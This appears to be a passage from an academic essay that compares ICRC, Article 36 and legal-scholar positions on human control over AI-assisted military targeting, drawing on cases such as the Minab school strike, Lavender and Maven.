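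Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, an ICRAC report from 2019, try to solve this by letting the required level of control vary. They keep Sharkey's scale, with small changes mainly to levels 4 and 5, and give human control three functions. A person should be able to stop a malfunction from harming civilians, someone should be legally accountable for a breach of the law, and a moral agent should make the decisions that affect people's lives and property.

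They then propose "if-then" rules. The "if" part describes what the mission is, where it takes place and how the system works, and the "then" part gives the level of control. Levels 1 and 2 are the default for every weapon. States may agree internationally on exceptions:

- Level 3 can be enough for a planned attack on an objective that the military already knows about and can locate with reasonable certainty. It can also be enough in places without civilians, such as the high seas or a desert, if a person checks for people whom the law protects, such as wounded soldiers.
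- Level 4 can be enough for purely defensive systems such as Iron Dome. In a later article, *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini narrow this to systems that defend only against objects, not people.
- Features that make a system less predictable, such as learned decision-making or the ability to circle for hours in search of a target, push the requirement back up to levels 1 and 2.

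Amoroso and Tamburrini's proposal handles the settings better than Sharkey's guidelines in one respect. They say that looking only at battlefield use is not enough, because people are involved throughout a weapon's life, including its development and testing. They want a treaty with a section on "control by design", which would require designers to give operators access to the system's sources of information, present the data in terms people can understand, and make the system explain its suggestions.

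At Minab, access to the sources might have shown operators how old the record was, but it would not have shown them the analyst's 2019 note, which was in a tool that wasn't connected to the database. If a system explained that it marked a truck because of its wheels, cargo bed and position beside a listed weapons store, the analyst could check each of these but would still not know why the threshold was 0.80 or who had listed the store. Amoroso and Tamburrini's design duties help operators question the items they receive, but they don't govern the choice of classes or the upkeep of records.

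Requiring stricter human control doesn't constrain the filter either. A trained classification model would probably count as learned decision-making and so require level 1 or 2, but a filtered list already meets that requirement because it is at level 2.

The exception for planned attacks is more troubling. Amoroso and Tamburrini justify it by saying that people have already made the targeting decision during planning, so the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. The school at Minab was a fixed site that the military thought it knew, and it appeared to be the kind of target for which Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept less control. US aircraft made a similar mistake in 1999, when they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* describes this as an attack that should have involved relatively little uncertainty, because the intended target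 was static and known.

Amoroso and Tamburrini could reply that neither attack met their standard of reasonable certainty. They may well be right, and the databases at Minab contained warnings that should have raised doubts. But the exception then depends on the quality of the records, which the operator at level 3 is poorly placed to judge.

The Dutch government has argued that commanders can exercise control over an attack at the planning stage. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that this works poorly for targets that turn up during an operation, and is risky among civilians because conditions may change after the weapon's release. They accept planning-stage control only if the limits on space and time are so tight that each targeting decision can be traced to a person.

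Two of their examples show when they think a person has chosen the targets. If someone fires a salvo of missiles at a particular line of tanks, the missiles may divide the tanks among themselves, but the person has chosen the targets. The British Brimstone missile can search a designated area for targets. They find "a missing link" between the person and the target in this case, although they call it borderline. The Royal Air Force found this mode incompatible with its rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and in 2007 it asked for a version that let a person select the target with a laser.

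Amoroso and Tamburrini don't apply their test to filters, but it can be applied to them. A commander who sets a system to list tanks in one valley for one hour, knowing that an enemy column is there, has come close to choosing the targets. An officer who sets a score for the whole population of Gaza has not chosen any particular person. If operators then approve the resulting list without examining it, the relocation claim implies that the officer made the judgement. Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's test, the link to a human decision is missing despite the officer's influence over the list.

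Their "if-then" format could also include the settings. One rule might be that if nobody has checked a record for two years, a person must deliberate about the target at level 1 with a current image. That would probably have exposed the error at Minab. Another might require staff to regularly examine a sample of what the filter rejected, which none of the five levels requires.

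## What the ICRC and Article 36 require of designers and users

Rules about records, classes and thresholds only work if someone has a duty to follow them. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, dated 11 April 2025, divides such duties between the people who build decision-support systems and the people who use them. The ICRC accepts that armed forces will go on using these systems, but in 2026 Article 36 called on states to halt the use of AI to recommend targets until international rules exist.

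### Why the ICRC leaves the legal decision with users

International humanitarian law requires the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack to determine whether it is lawful, and they remain accountable for that decision. The ICRC concludes that software may do technical work for a commander but may not make the decision. For example, some states use software to estimate civilian casualties. A commander can use the estimate as one source of information but must still judge whether the expected harm would be excessive.

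Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) explain in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* why developers would find it difficult to settle such questions in advance, even with a very good model. They wrote the report for a joint project of the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), though the views are their own. One difficulty is that the law compares civilian harm with military advantage, which have no common unit. Another is that a target's status may change long after someone wrote the program. A house, for example, stops being a military objective when enemy forces no longer use it.

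Boulanin and colleagues discuss autonomous weapons, but both difficulties also apply to a filter's settings. The hypothetical truck's score of 0.83 for "military truck" stays the same whether the truck carries shells or flour, and whether or not a family is standing beside it.

The ICRC calls someone a "human rubber stamp" if they plan, decide on or launch an attack solely on the basis of a system's output, without assessing whether the attack is lawful in light of all the information reasonably available. This test depends more on what information the person considers than on how quickly they decide. B., who spent about 20 seconds on each man Lavender had marked and checked only his sex, would fail it, as would an analyst who studied the truck's entry for an hour but consulted nothing else. An officer who had just heard from a patrol that the truck was delivering shells and that no civilians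 were nearby might pass even if they approved the strike in 20 seconds.

Relying on the output alone is especially risky in war because enemies try to deceive the system, and because people change how they behave once fighting starts, which can quickly make training data less useful. The ICRC also warns that errors can build up when one system feeds another. If three linked systems each independently introduce errors in 5% of cases, and none corrects the others, about 14% of the final results will be wrong (1 − 0.95³).

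### Who owes which duty

An annex to the submission contains 16 preliminary recommendations on decision-support systems. The ICRC counts everyone who helps design, develop or program a system as a developer. Users include military decision-makers and others who command the system's use. A commander who configures Maven for an operation is therefore a user in the ICRC's terms, even though choosing the settings also makes that commander a designer.

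| Who | What the ICRC asks of them |
| --- | --- |
| Developers | Build interfaces that don't overwhelm users, that show how current the data are and how much weight they carry, and that let users challenge a result |
| Developers | Test the system in conditions that simulate war, including civilian behaviour, enemy deception and users' tendency to over-rely on it |
| Developers | Re-test after changes in use or function, or when results in war fall short, and tell users about the limits of the tests |
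| Developers and users | Make sure that input data are reliable and represent the place of use, including its civilians, and reduce bias |
| Users | Ask first whether the task suits such a system at all |
| Users | Check its output against all other reasonably available intelligence, and never base a legal assessment on the output alone |
| Users | Review afterwards how the system performed and how people responded to it |
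| Armed forces | Train users, restrict the system to tasks for which someone has tested it, and consider slowing down to leave time for deliberation |
| States | Preserve human control, adopt suitable doctrine and procedures, and include these systems in weapons reviews where they form part of a weapon or its expected use |

Some of these duties are directly relevant to Minab. If the interface had shown how current the data were, operators could have seen that the school's record was old. The ICRC also makes developers and users jointly responsible for the quality of the input data, but Palantir's contracts gave the government primary responsibility for it.

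Database owners don't fit well into this scheme. If the DIA neither developed Maven nor commanded its use for the strikes, the duty to ensure reliable data falls on Palantir and Centcom, although the DIA was responsible for the database. The United States could assign the DIA a duty through its own procedures, but the annex doesn't single out database owners.

It doesn't mention thresholds either. The closest recommendation is to re-test a system after any modification that alters its function or effects. Lowering Lavender's threshold would have altered its effects, so the 90% accuracy figure from the earlier sample would no longer have been enough. But the ICRC asks developers to do the re-testing, and in B.'s account officers lowered the threshold on days when they ran short of targets. The rule would have worked only if officers had to notify the developers, or if the software had blocked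 untested settings.

The ICRC's recommendation on reviews after an operation addresses faulty classes that keep putting clinics on the list, a problem Sharkey's conditions leave open. The ICRC wants a procedure for suspending the whole system until someone has modified, retested and re-reviewed it.

The ICRC words users' duty to check other sources more strictly than any of the developers' duties. Users "must" assess information from all sources reasonably available, while developers "should" build and test the system well. One reason the ICRC gives is that other sources may show the output is incomplete, so this check can sometimes reveal items the system missed as well as items it listed wrongly. If a patrol reports a missile launcher that the system didn't list, a user who compares the report with the system's list will notice the omission.

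### Control measures before and during an attack

Boulanin and colleagues sort measures for controlling autonomous weapons into three types:

1. Controls on the weapon limit the types of target it may attack, the area and duration of its operation, and its effects. They also include ways to deactivate it.
2. Controls on the environment keep civilians and the weapon apart, for instance by using it only where there are no civilians or by setting up barriers and warnings.
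3. Controls through human-machine interaction let a person supervise the weapon and intervene.

For a filtered list, these correspond roughly to the factors in the earlier formula for wrongful approvals. Keeping the system away from civilian areas means it scans fewer objects that would be unlawful to attack. Narrower target classes or a stricter threshold reduce the filter's false-alarm rate, and better review reduces the operator's rate of wrongful approval.

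In the earlier example, the first operator wrongly approved about 20 items from the strict list. If the commander used the same system only in an area with 990 unlawful objects, a tenth as many, the same operator would wrongly approve about two. The commander's choice of area would reduce wrongful approvals as much as making the operator ten times less likely to approve an unlawful item.

Commanders mostly cannot exclude civilians from an area within a city. Boulanin and colleagues acknowledge that this will be hard in populated areas, and say that commanders will need other controls there.

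By the same formula, a strict filter can make up for a poor review in the total, but Boulanin and colleagues reject this trade-off as a matter of law. They say users need to make a judgement about the specific attack, and human involvement at earlier stages "cannot be a substitute" for control measures at the point of use. An operator using a filter that is wrong once in a thousand cases still can't tell from its output whether a particular truck is the one mistake.

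Using a version of Sharkey's classification, Boulanin and colleagues say that a person who chooses a target from a list or approves a proposed one controls the weapon only if the deliberation is adequate and meaningful. If the person approves the machine's calculation without such deliberation, the system may in effect be an autonomous weapon "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one.

### What the ICRC has said since April 2025

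The ICRC has become more openly sceptical that AI will protect civilians. In April 2025 it wrote that well-designed systems might do so by helping commanders choose less harmful weapons, or by tracking civilian movements and alerting troops. But in a Security Council statement that September (*UN Security Council*), it recalled that promoters had once called chemical weapons more benign than artillery, and blinding lasers less lethal than bullets. It said that the most technologically sophisticated current wars had not brought better outcomes for civilians. Its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, again disputed claims of more humane and precise weapons in November 2026, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Rotes Kreuz* (2026).

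The ICRC still conditionally accepts decision-support systems. Its *Working paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2025), written for a UN General Assembly committee, repeats that they may reduce harm, but adds that armed forces must use them only within legal, policy and doctrinal frameworks that respect humanitarian law. Good engineering can't replace such a framework, because if a military's policy permits attacks on a class of building that it is unlawful to attack, a more accurate system will find those buildings faster.

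Two posts on the ICRC's blog, which are not official positions, discuss how far to trust a system's design. *Collaboration without over-reliance* (2026) reports that many states agree that the choice of training data and methods of classifying objects affects whether armed forces can use a system lawfully. It warns that this may lead states to trust their suppliers too much. *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) argues that the protection of civilian infrastructure depends less on technical performance than on legal discipline, transparency and human judgement.

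The ICRC wants stricter limits on target classes when no person reviews each target. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons whose target profiles represent people and restricting other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. As an example of an object whose status can change, it describes a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before the strike. The same month, the ICRC and the UN warned in a joint appeal that machines were close to targeting humans autonomously, as ABC News reported in *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

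The annex sets a much looser limit for decision-support systems. Armed forces must not use them to produce profiles or recommendations that feed directly into weapons that attack people "without further human intervention". A list of suspected militants could therefore be acceptable if someone properly reviews each name, but not if it goes straight to a weapon. The recommendation doesn't specify how much intervention is enough. If Boulanin and colleagues are right about rubber-stamping, using a list that officers approve at 20 seconds a name is very close to using the weapon the ICRC wants to ban.

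Spoljaric told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that human judgement remains necessary to assess every attack, however accurate a system is and however well it follows humanitarian law. She also said that the ICRC does not want to stop all military uses of AI. The Egyptian outlet Sada El-Balad and the Iranian outlet Javan Online reported the speech.

### Article 36's four elements of control

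Article 36 wanted human control over individual attacks because a legal judgement about a whole campaign can hide unlawful strikes. Its 2016 background paper allows that one attack may include several strikes, such as strikes on each vehicle in a group whose location the commander knows. As the vehicles spread over a wider area, the commander knows less about each one's surroundings, and at some point can no longer make a reasonable legal assessment of them together. Article 36 doesn't say exactly where that point is.

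On this view, an officer who approves "military trucks" as a class of target for a week has not judged an attack. The same is true of an officer who approves 40 listed trucks with one click if they are scattered across a province. The officer might be able to judge them together if they formed one convoy on an empty road.

The paper then lists four key elements of control:

1. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, so that users can understand how it works.
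2. Users need accurate information about the outcome they seek, the technology and the context of use.
3. People must exercise judgement and act in time, with a possibility of timely intervention.
4. A framework of accountability must cover the commander and also the wider system that produces and maintains the technology and supplies the information.

The first element is mainly a task for developers. The second also involves database owners and intelligence staff, and the third concerns the people in charge of the attack. The fourth applies to all of them, including database owners, whom the ICRC's definitions of developers and users don't clearly cover.

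Article 36 accepts that a commander's information may come from many people and machines, but somebody has to bring it together to make an informed judgement. At Minab, the information was spread across the US military. An analyst knew that the site had changed, other officials knew that the records carried warnings, and the commanders knew the plan of attack, but nobody with the authority to approve the strike appears to have combined this information properly.

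### How a target profile differs from a filter

The 2019 Article 36 discussion paper *Target profiles* examines weapons that apply force when their sensors detect a set of conditions, called a target profile. For an anti-vehicle mine, the profile might be a weight of more than 150 kilograms on its pressure plate. A tank matches that profile, but so does a tractor. The profile therefore only approximates what the designers intended to target, and the commander has to know what else matches it.

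Under Article 36, testers should find out what the weapon will strike in practice and report this, but the commander need not know every sensor value. If a civilian lorry's engine would also trigger a weapon's heat sensor, testers would mislead commanders by testing the sensor only on armoured vehicles and reporting that the weapon attacks armoured vehicles.

Suppose an army disconnects the mine's explosive and wires the pressure plate to an operator's screen. The profile is still 150 kilograms, but a match now produces an alert and a camera image. When a tractor drives over the plate, the operator can see that it is a tractor and do nothing. The original mine would have exploded without anyone evaluating what had set it off.

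The operator also makes a broad profile less dangerous. If a weapon used the strict settings in the earlier example as its target profile and fired at every match, it would strike all 99 unlawful items on the list. The careful operator wrongly approved only about five of them. Designers can therefore reasonably accept more false alarms in a filter than in an autonomous weapon, if someone reviews the list carefully.

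Developers and operators may each rely on the other to limit errors. Developers may choose a loose threshold because they expect operators to remove the errors, while operators may approve most items because they believe the developers have tested the system. Both assumptions would sound reasonable, but together they would leave most errors uncorrected.

In 2019 Article 36 distinguished weapons that apply force to a "what" from those that apply it to a "where and when". A mine attacks whatever matches its profile, while an artillery crew attacks a place that a person has chosen, even if a computer helps with the aiming. A strike on coordinates from a filtered list belongs to the second group, at least in form, because a person approves the place and time. But a profile may already have largely determined the place. The 2019 categories don't capture that earlier selection, which Article 36's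 2026 call addresses.

The 2019 paper also raises a problem with software that marks protected people and objects. The law presumes that an object is civilian unless there is evidence to the contrary. If a weapon withholds fire only when it recognises a medical emblem or other sign of protection, civilians effectively have to identify themselves to the machine. The ICRC still suggests developing tools that recognise such emblems and alert the armed forces. These positions are compatible if people treat an alert as a reason to stop but don't treat the absence of one as permission to attack, since a building without a blue box on Maven's map may still be a school.

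### The call for a halt

Article 36's *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, by Richard Moyes with Albane Guyot, asks governments to stop using AI to recommend targets in war until they agree on international rules for it. Those rules should prevent such systems from being the primary basis for life-and-death decisions. States would have to make the process traceable and disclose which AI targeting functions they use and what harm these cause. People would have a right to keep their personal data out of the systems, and companies would have to protect that right.

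Moyes and Guyot argue that biased data can lead to attacks on the wrong people. They also object to the surveillance that such systems may encourage, and to the mass labelling of people for purposes of violence. These objections would apply to the system Abraham's sources describe even if it identified militants accurately, because it scored almost everyone in Gaza.

They add that AI targeting, like autonomous weapons, threatens a body of law built around moments when a morally engaged person makes a decision. They think international discussion has so far been broadly permissive and may legitimise a slide into more automated violence. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that the UN held its first meeting devoted to military AI and international security only in June 2026.

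These reasons fit some systems much better than others. Personal data and social labels matter greatly for a list of suspected militants, but have little to do with a model that finds tanks in satellite images of a desert, which the halt would also cover. For the tank model, Article 36 has to rely mainly on its argument about preserving human decisions, which is weaker if an operator has plenty of time to examine each tank.

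### Where the two organisations agree and differ

The ICRC allows armed forces to use decision-support systems for targeting now, under conditions, while Article 36 does not. The gap may be smaller in practice. The ICRC wants users to decide first whether a system suits the task, and to restrict it to tasks and contexts for which it has been rigorously tested and reviewed. If the accounts of Lavender are accurate, the military's use of it would have failed several of these conditions. Article 36's proposed rules would stop such systems from being the *primary* basis for a targeting decision, but would not permanently bar AI from contributing to one.

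The ICRC says that the output must not be the *sole* basis of a legal assessment. On its own, this wording allows the output to be the primary basis. The IDF already says that neither Lavender nor Habsora may be the sole basis for a target. If an officer adds one weak piece of intelligence to a high score, the score is no longer the sole basis, but it is probably still the primary one. The ICRC also says that users must consult all reasonably available sources, which closes much of this gap, but an army that adopted only the "sole basis" wording would leave it open.

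The ICRC and Article 36 also assign duties differently. The ICRC asks users to check each recommendation and developers to build a system that makes this possible. In its FAQ, it also encourages technology companies to assess how armed forces might use their products and to avoid contributing to violations of the law. Article 36 puts the first duty on states, which would have to stop and negotiate before any user saw a list. Its transparency rule would give outsiders information such as which targeting functions an army uses and whom they have harmed. The ICRC's annex mostly leaves such information with developers, users and the state.

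Both organisations say that good design cannot replace the user's judgement. Spoljaric says so clearly in her speech, and in 2016 Article 36 called the idea of programming the legal judgement into a machine "an abrogation of human legal agency". However, Boulanin and colleagues report that some participants in their 2019 workshop thought more sophisticated autonomous weapons might one day need less control by users during an attack. Those participants still accepted that users need practical control measures, so the disagreement was mainly about what future technology might permit.

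Both organisations therefore seem to recognise the designers' power without accepting it as a substitute for users' judgement, but they recognise different aspects of it. The ICRC's annex mostly treats developers as people who can help users by showing them the age of the data, or hinder them by overwhelming them with information. It contains little about how a class or a threshold determines which targets users consider. Article 36 comes closer to addressing this influence when it objects to systems that "generate" targets.

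Neither position refutes the claim that control passes to designers in practice. A rule that operators must judge each attack doesn't show that they do, and the ICRC warns of rubber-stamping because it thinks they may not. In its September 2025 statement, the ICRC said that rubber-stamping could replace human judgement, but did not say that the judgement would pass to developers.

### The objections to each position

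Critics can say that armed forces won't have time to make the checks the ICRC asks for. Suppose an analyst needs half an hour to compare one target with other sources. At 330 targets a day, roughly the later pace of the Iran campaign, the checks would take 165 hours of work a day, or about 21 analysts on eight-hour shifts, which a large military could manage. At the thousand decisions an hour that US Army leaders hope for, they would take 500 analysts working at the same time, far more than a cell of 20 could provide.

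The phrase "reasonably available" makes this worse. An operator with a minute for each target can reasonably consult less information than one with an hour, so commanders who speed up the process may also reduce what the rule seems to require. The ICRC's answer is "tactical patience", deliberately slowing down at certain points to leave time for deliberation, but it only says that armed forces should "consider" how to maintain this practice. At Minab, the records contained warnings, which commanders set aside to save time.

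Still, the objection doesn't apply equally to all targets. A missile launcher may move before an analyst has finished checking it, and people could die because of the delay. But an analyst can take half an hour to check a building on a list for the first day of a planned war. For such targets, the ICRC's checks fail only if commanders choose a pace that their staff can't match.

The main objection to Article 36's halt is that it may take away tools that protect civilians. A good filter might find an ammunition depot in open country that analysts had missed, so the commander would not have to attack the one beside a village. Without the filter, people would still choose targets, and they could make mistakes working with old maps and too little time.

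Article 36 replies that actual harm should count for more than imagined benefits, and that AI targeting has so far brought more attacks with little human evaluation. That is a serious reply, but it doesn't establish what AI itself contributed. A war may become more destructive because commanders want more targets, because they tolerate more civilian deaths, or because software makes both easier. Separating these causes would require comparing similar operations with and without the software, which Article 36 doesn't do. Governments that claim the software protects civilians also need such a comparison to support their claim.

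The halt would also leave many protective tools in use, because it applies only to target recommendations. Armed forces could still use AI to track civilians, estimate casualties or choose a smaller weapon. They could probably also use it to check a proposed target against recent images, as Palantir's new functions in Maven reportedly do. The line between checking and recommending targets is not always clear, since a program that checks 50 proposed targets and flags ten as doubtful has also produced a list of the other 40.

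Another difficulty is that the temporary halt could last for many years. Article 36 would end it once adequate rules exist, but states have not even agreed to begin negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons, and they have discussed decision-support systems far less. Any lives that good filters might have saved in that time would count against the halt, just as lives lost to bad filters would count against letting their use continue.

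## The argument that operator review is enough

Article 36's halt would be unnecessary if operator review already kept attacks under human control. The best argument that it does starts from international humanitarian law, which gives people the duty to check a target and makes no exception for those who use software.

### Who has to verify the target

Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Lawyers call this the duty of target verification. The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, but Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, treats the duty as also part of customary law, which would bind both states (Sari, 2026, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*).

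The duty to verify doesn't depend on the tool. An officer has to verify the truck beside the farm building whether a scout reported it or it appeared on Maven's list. The ICRC reads users' duties in the same way.

A filtered list also avoids a difficulty that Sari finds in autonomous weapons. Someone who launches such a weapon may know only the category of target it will search for, such as enemy radars. Sari argues that the duty to verify a target concerns the actual person or object under attack, so nobody can fully fulfil it at launch, before the weapon has found a particular radar. With a filtered list, the software finds a particular truck before the operator decides, so the operator has a definite object to verify. The operator can then also weigh the expected harm to civilians, which Sari says must come after verification.

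This is a strong argument about responsibility. After Minab, the UN mission could conclude that the United States had failed to verify the target and that an outdated database was no excuse. But the legal duty to verify was just as clear on the morning of the strike, and that did not ensure that anyone carried it out.

Article 57 may also cover some designers, because it applies to people who plan an attack as well as those who decide on it. A commander who lowers the threshold to fill tomorrow's target list has probably done part of the planning, and would then share the duty of verification with the person who approves the strike. Most developers and database owners would not have this duty on that reading. A developer who chose a default threshold two years ago, for example, did not plan an attack.

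Article 57(3) is harder to apply to filtered lists. When an attacker can choose between several military objectives that offer a similar advantage, it requires the attacker to choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. In the earlier example of two ammunition depots, the filter had left the safer one off the list. The operator therefore did not have the choice that Article 57(3) regulates, and broke no rule by attacking the depot beside the village.

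### Dividing verification into four elements

Writing about autonomous weapons, Sari divides verification into information gathering, reliability assessment, legal characterisation and individuation (establishing which particular person or object the attack is aimed at). The table below extends his division to filtered lists, which is an inference from his paper.

| Element | Filter | Designers | Operator |
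| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information gathering | Searches the connected sources and displays the results | Configuring commanders choose the feeds, and database owners decide what to record | Looks for information outside those sources |
| Reliability assessment | Supplies a score and perhaps the date of a record | Developers test the model, and database owners correct or flag old records | Compares the item with an independent source |
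| Legal characterisation | Assigns a class, such as "military truck" | Developers define the class that stands in for the legal category | Decides whether this object is a military objective now |
| Individuation | Picks one object out of thousands | Developers or configuring commanders set the threshold an object must reach | Confirms which object the strike will hit |

The operator has the strongest role in legal characterisation because the operator, perhaps with a lawyer's help, is usually the first person who can ask whether a particular truck is a military objective.

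The legal scholars Taylor Woodcock and Jessica Dorsey argue that the way a system presents its output shapes this legal judgement. Suppose one screen labels the truck "military truck, 0.83" and another shows the same video with the words "truck, load unknown". An operator looking at the first screen is likely to ask whether the label is right, while one looking at the second is more likely to ask what the truck is carrying and for whom, which is much closer to the legal question. Sari likewise writes that automated processes may narrow an operator's decision to confirmation.

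A defender of operator review can fairly answer that every briefing frames its subject and that armed forces can demand a better screen. But developers would have to build that screen, so the operator's independence would still depend partly on their work.

Operators are weaker at assessing the reliability of intelligence. In NATO's targeting procedure, staff carry out "quality control" by checking whether intelligence is accurate and current and whether its sources are credible. Sari considers such judgements hard to automate, although software can compare sources. He cites reports that Israel's Habsora checks whether a flagged phone number is at a particular address before it generates an alert. This check does not show who is carrying the phone, and B. attributed most of Lavender's errors to phones that had changed hands. An operator who sees that the phone and address match may reasonably,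 but wrongly, think that someone has already checked the person's identity.

At Minab, individuation succeeded, because the missiles hit the building the planners had chosen, which was a school. The failure began with information gathering, since the 2019 note never reached the targeting database. Commanders then set aside the warnings about reliability, and the wrong legal characterisation followed. Checking the coordinates again would only have confirmed that the missiles were going to the chosen building.

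Sari's analysis of individuation also challenges the claim that operator review is enough. He argues that target selection is not fully automated even in an autonomous weapon, because people choose the category and the target profile before launch. If those earlier choices make the weapon's selection partly human, then filtering targets before the operator reviews them should make the operator's selection partly automated. It would be inconsistent to count the designers' contribution when a weapon fires by itself but ignore it when an operator approves the target.

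### What US policy counts as the operator's selection

The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, also gives great weight to the operator's choice. Its definition of an autonomous weapon is close to the ICRC's. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Software may alert the operator to potential targets and rank them, and the weapon is still semi-autonomous as long as the operator makes the selection.

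These definitions come from the January 2023 text. Sari still quotes that version in a paper whose online sources he last consulted in August 2026, though this doesn't rule out a later revision.

The directive supports the claim that operator review is enough, because it distinguishes cueing a target from selecting it. An operator who is offered 40 trucks can decline all of them. But the directive classifies a weapon by what it does after activation, regardless of how the operator reached the decision. Suppose two operators each approve ten of the 40 trucks. One spent two hours comparing them with other intelligence, and the other clicked through them in three minutes. The missiles fired at those trucks count as semi-autonomous in both cases.

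The directive also classifies weapons, and Maven by itself is not a weapon because it applies no force. The weapon used at Minab was a cruise missile, and Sari notes that a missile flying to coordinates fixed in advance cannot select targets. Nothing about such a strike is autonomous under the directive's test. The test describes the missile correctly but doesn't help anyone judge the list the target came from.

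### Commanders and filtered intelligence

Merel Ekelhof, who studies the law and practice of military targeting, and others argue that control has always been spread across a process in which commanders rely on filtered intelligence. If they are right, no large army has ever met the standard of critics who want the last person in that process to have seen everything.

NATO's procedure for planned attacks, which Sari describes in detail, supports this. Before an attack, an object has to pass through several stages:

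1. The North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political body, approves the sets of targets that staff may consider.
2. Staff locate and describe an object and assess its significance. If it meets the standard, an authority such as a national or component command puts it on the Candidate Target List.
3. Reviewers check the intelligence, and then whether the object is a lawful target that the rules of engagement allow forces to attack. Validated targets go on the Joint Target List or the Restricted Target List. There is also a No-Strike List.
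4. Staff rank the targets by the commander's aims, consider suitable weapons and assess the expected civilian harm. Approved targets go on the Joint Prioritized Target List.
5. Before engaging, the attacking unit confirms that the object in front of it is the validated target.

The commander therefore sees only a small part of what the staff considered. The staff may have dropped a bridge because it lay outside the approved sets, because the intelligence was too old, or because an attack would have contradicted the alliance's public messages. Sari himself describes the criteria as successive filters, and a software threshold of 0.80 adds another.

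Ekelhof's argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks that filtering in itself destroys control, but it gives less support to the claim that operator review is enough. If control comes from the whole process, it depends on every stage, and a badly chosen threshold weakens it just as careless validation does. The argument is therefore a reason to examine whoever is responsible for the earlier stages, including the designers.

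In NATO's procedure, an authority also decides whether to advance each object. A threshold separates objects in the same way, but the person who set it at 0.80 chose a rule and never considered the depot it excluded for scoring 0.78.

### Questioning an officer and questioning a threshold

A commander can ask a staff officer why the list contains no depot in open country. The officer might remember one, explain that the image was too poor to be sure, and offer to send a drone the next morning. The officer may even raise the matter unasked, after noticing that the only depot on the list is next to a village. A threshold gives no such prompt, so someone has to suspect that an object is missing, lower the threshold and search again.

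Thresholds also have advantages over an officer's judgement. A threshold treats equal scores equally, whereas an officer may be stricter on a bad day. A threshold is also easier to examine in some respects, provided that someone has the access and time. Staff can record it, apply it again to last month's data and count the errors, whereas an officer may forget why an object was dropped or move to another post.

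How soon an operator gets an answer matters most. The 18th Airborne Corps's 90-day revision cycles were fast for military software, but they couldn't have helped an operator who needed to resolve a doubt about a truck the same afternoon. That operator would need either permission to change the settings or someone on duty who understands them.

Speed also weakens Ekelhof's argument for some attacks. The full procedure applies to targets that staff know about in advance. When a target turns up too late for that procedure, forces use a shortened one called dynamic targeting. According to US doctrine quoted by Sari, such targets "might not be characterized to the same level of detail". A filter is especially useful for finding a launcher that has just come out of hiding, but fewer people will have examined that launcher before the operator reviews it.

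### Command instead of control

Some military researchers propose "meaningful human command" as a better standard than "meaningful human control". In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that meaningful human control assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. They expect the human role to shift from control to command as machines become more capable. They note that the UN expert group on autonomous weapons has also moved away from the older phrase and now uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

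Their distinction between command and control comes from military doctrine. The Australian Defence Force holds that a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and that a commander's job is to decide and lead. Control is narrower and concerns the execution of orders. Hepworth and colleagues build on mission command, which began in the Prussian army and has since been adopted by NATO. Under mission command, the commander explains an operation's purpose, sets the limits and the acceptable risk, and trusts subordinates to work out how to achieve that purpose.

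The idea suits filtered lists in one way, since nobody would expect a commander to look through 10,000 objects personally. The commander could order a targeting cell to cut the enemy's ammunition supply without attacking anything within 500 metres of a village, and leave the search to analysts and their software.

But if commanders have to set the acceptable risk, they have to consider the threshold, because the number of unlawful items on the list depends on it. A commander who accepts the developer's default without asking about its false-alarm rate has not fully done this, however careful the operator is afterwards. Meaningful human command would therefore require commanders to take responsibility for the settings, in addition to operator review.

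A filter also probably cannot take a subordinate's place. Mission command depends on subordinates who understand the commander's purpose. If the enemy starts moving shells in bread vans, a sergeant who knows that the aim is to stop ammunition will report it, but a filter built to find military trucks will still list only military trucks. Hepworth and colleagues recognise such limits. They ask whether machines can meet the principles of mission command, and for several principles they answer "Yes and No", depending on the context.

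Roff and Moyes would object on other grounds, because they don't accept a higher commander's orders as a substitute for a legal judgement on each attack. If they are right, better command could improve the list and its instructions, but someone would still have to judge each target.

### Testing the promise of fewer civilian deaths

Supporters of these systems also claim that the technology protects civilians. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports that a Palantir spokesperson told Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, and the news site The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026), published after the Minab strike, cites former military officials in reporting that AI would have been unlikely to make the same error.

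*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study published by Airwars and The Intercept in November 2026, examines one of Maven's first deployments. It relies on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, which reports that Maven reached US special forces at Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. The study compares Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. The table gives the figures as Bot Mutiny reports them, with deaths per strike calculated from them.

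| | Two years before | Two years after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The increase in strikes accounts for most of the 54 additional deaths. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher toll per strike accounts for about 19 of the additional deaths. More strikes are to be expected from software intended to find more targets faster, but deaths per strike also rose, although the software's supporters promise that they will fall.

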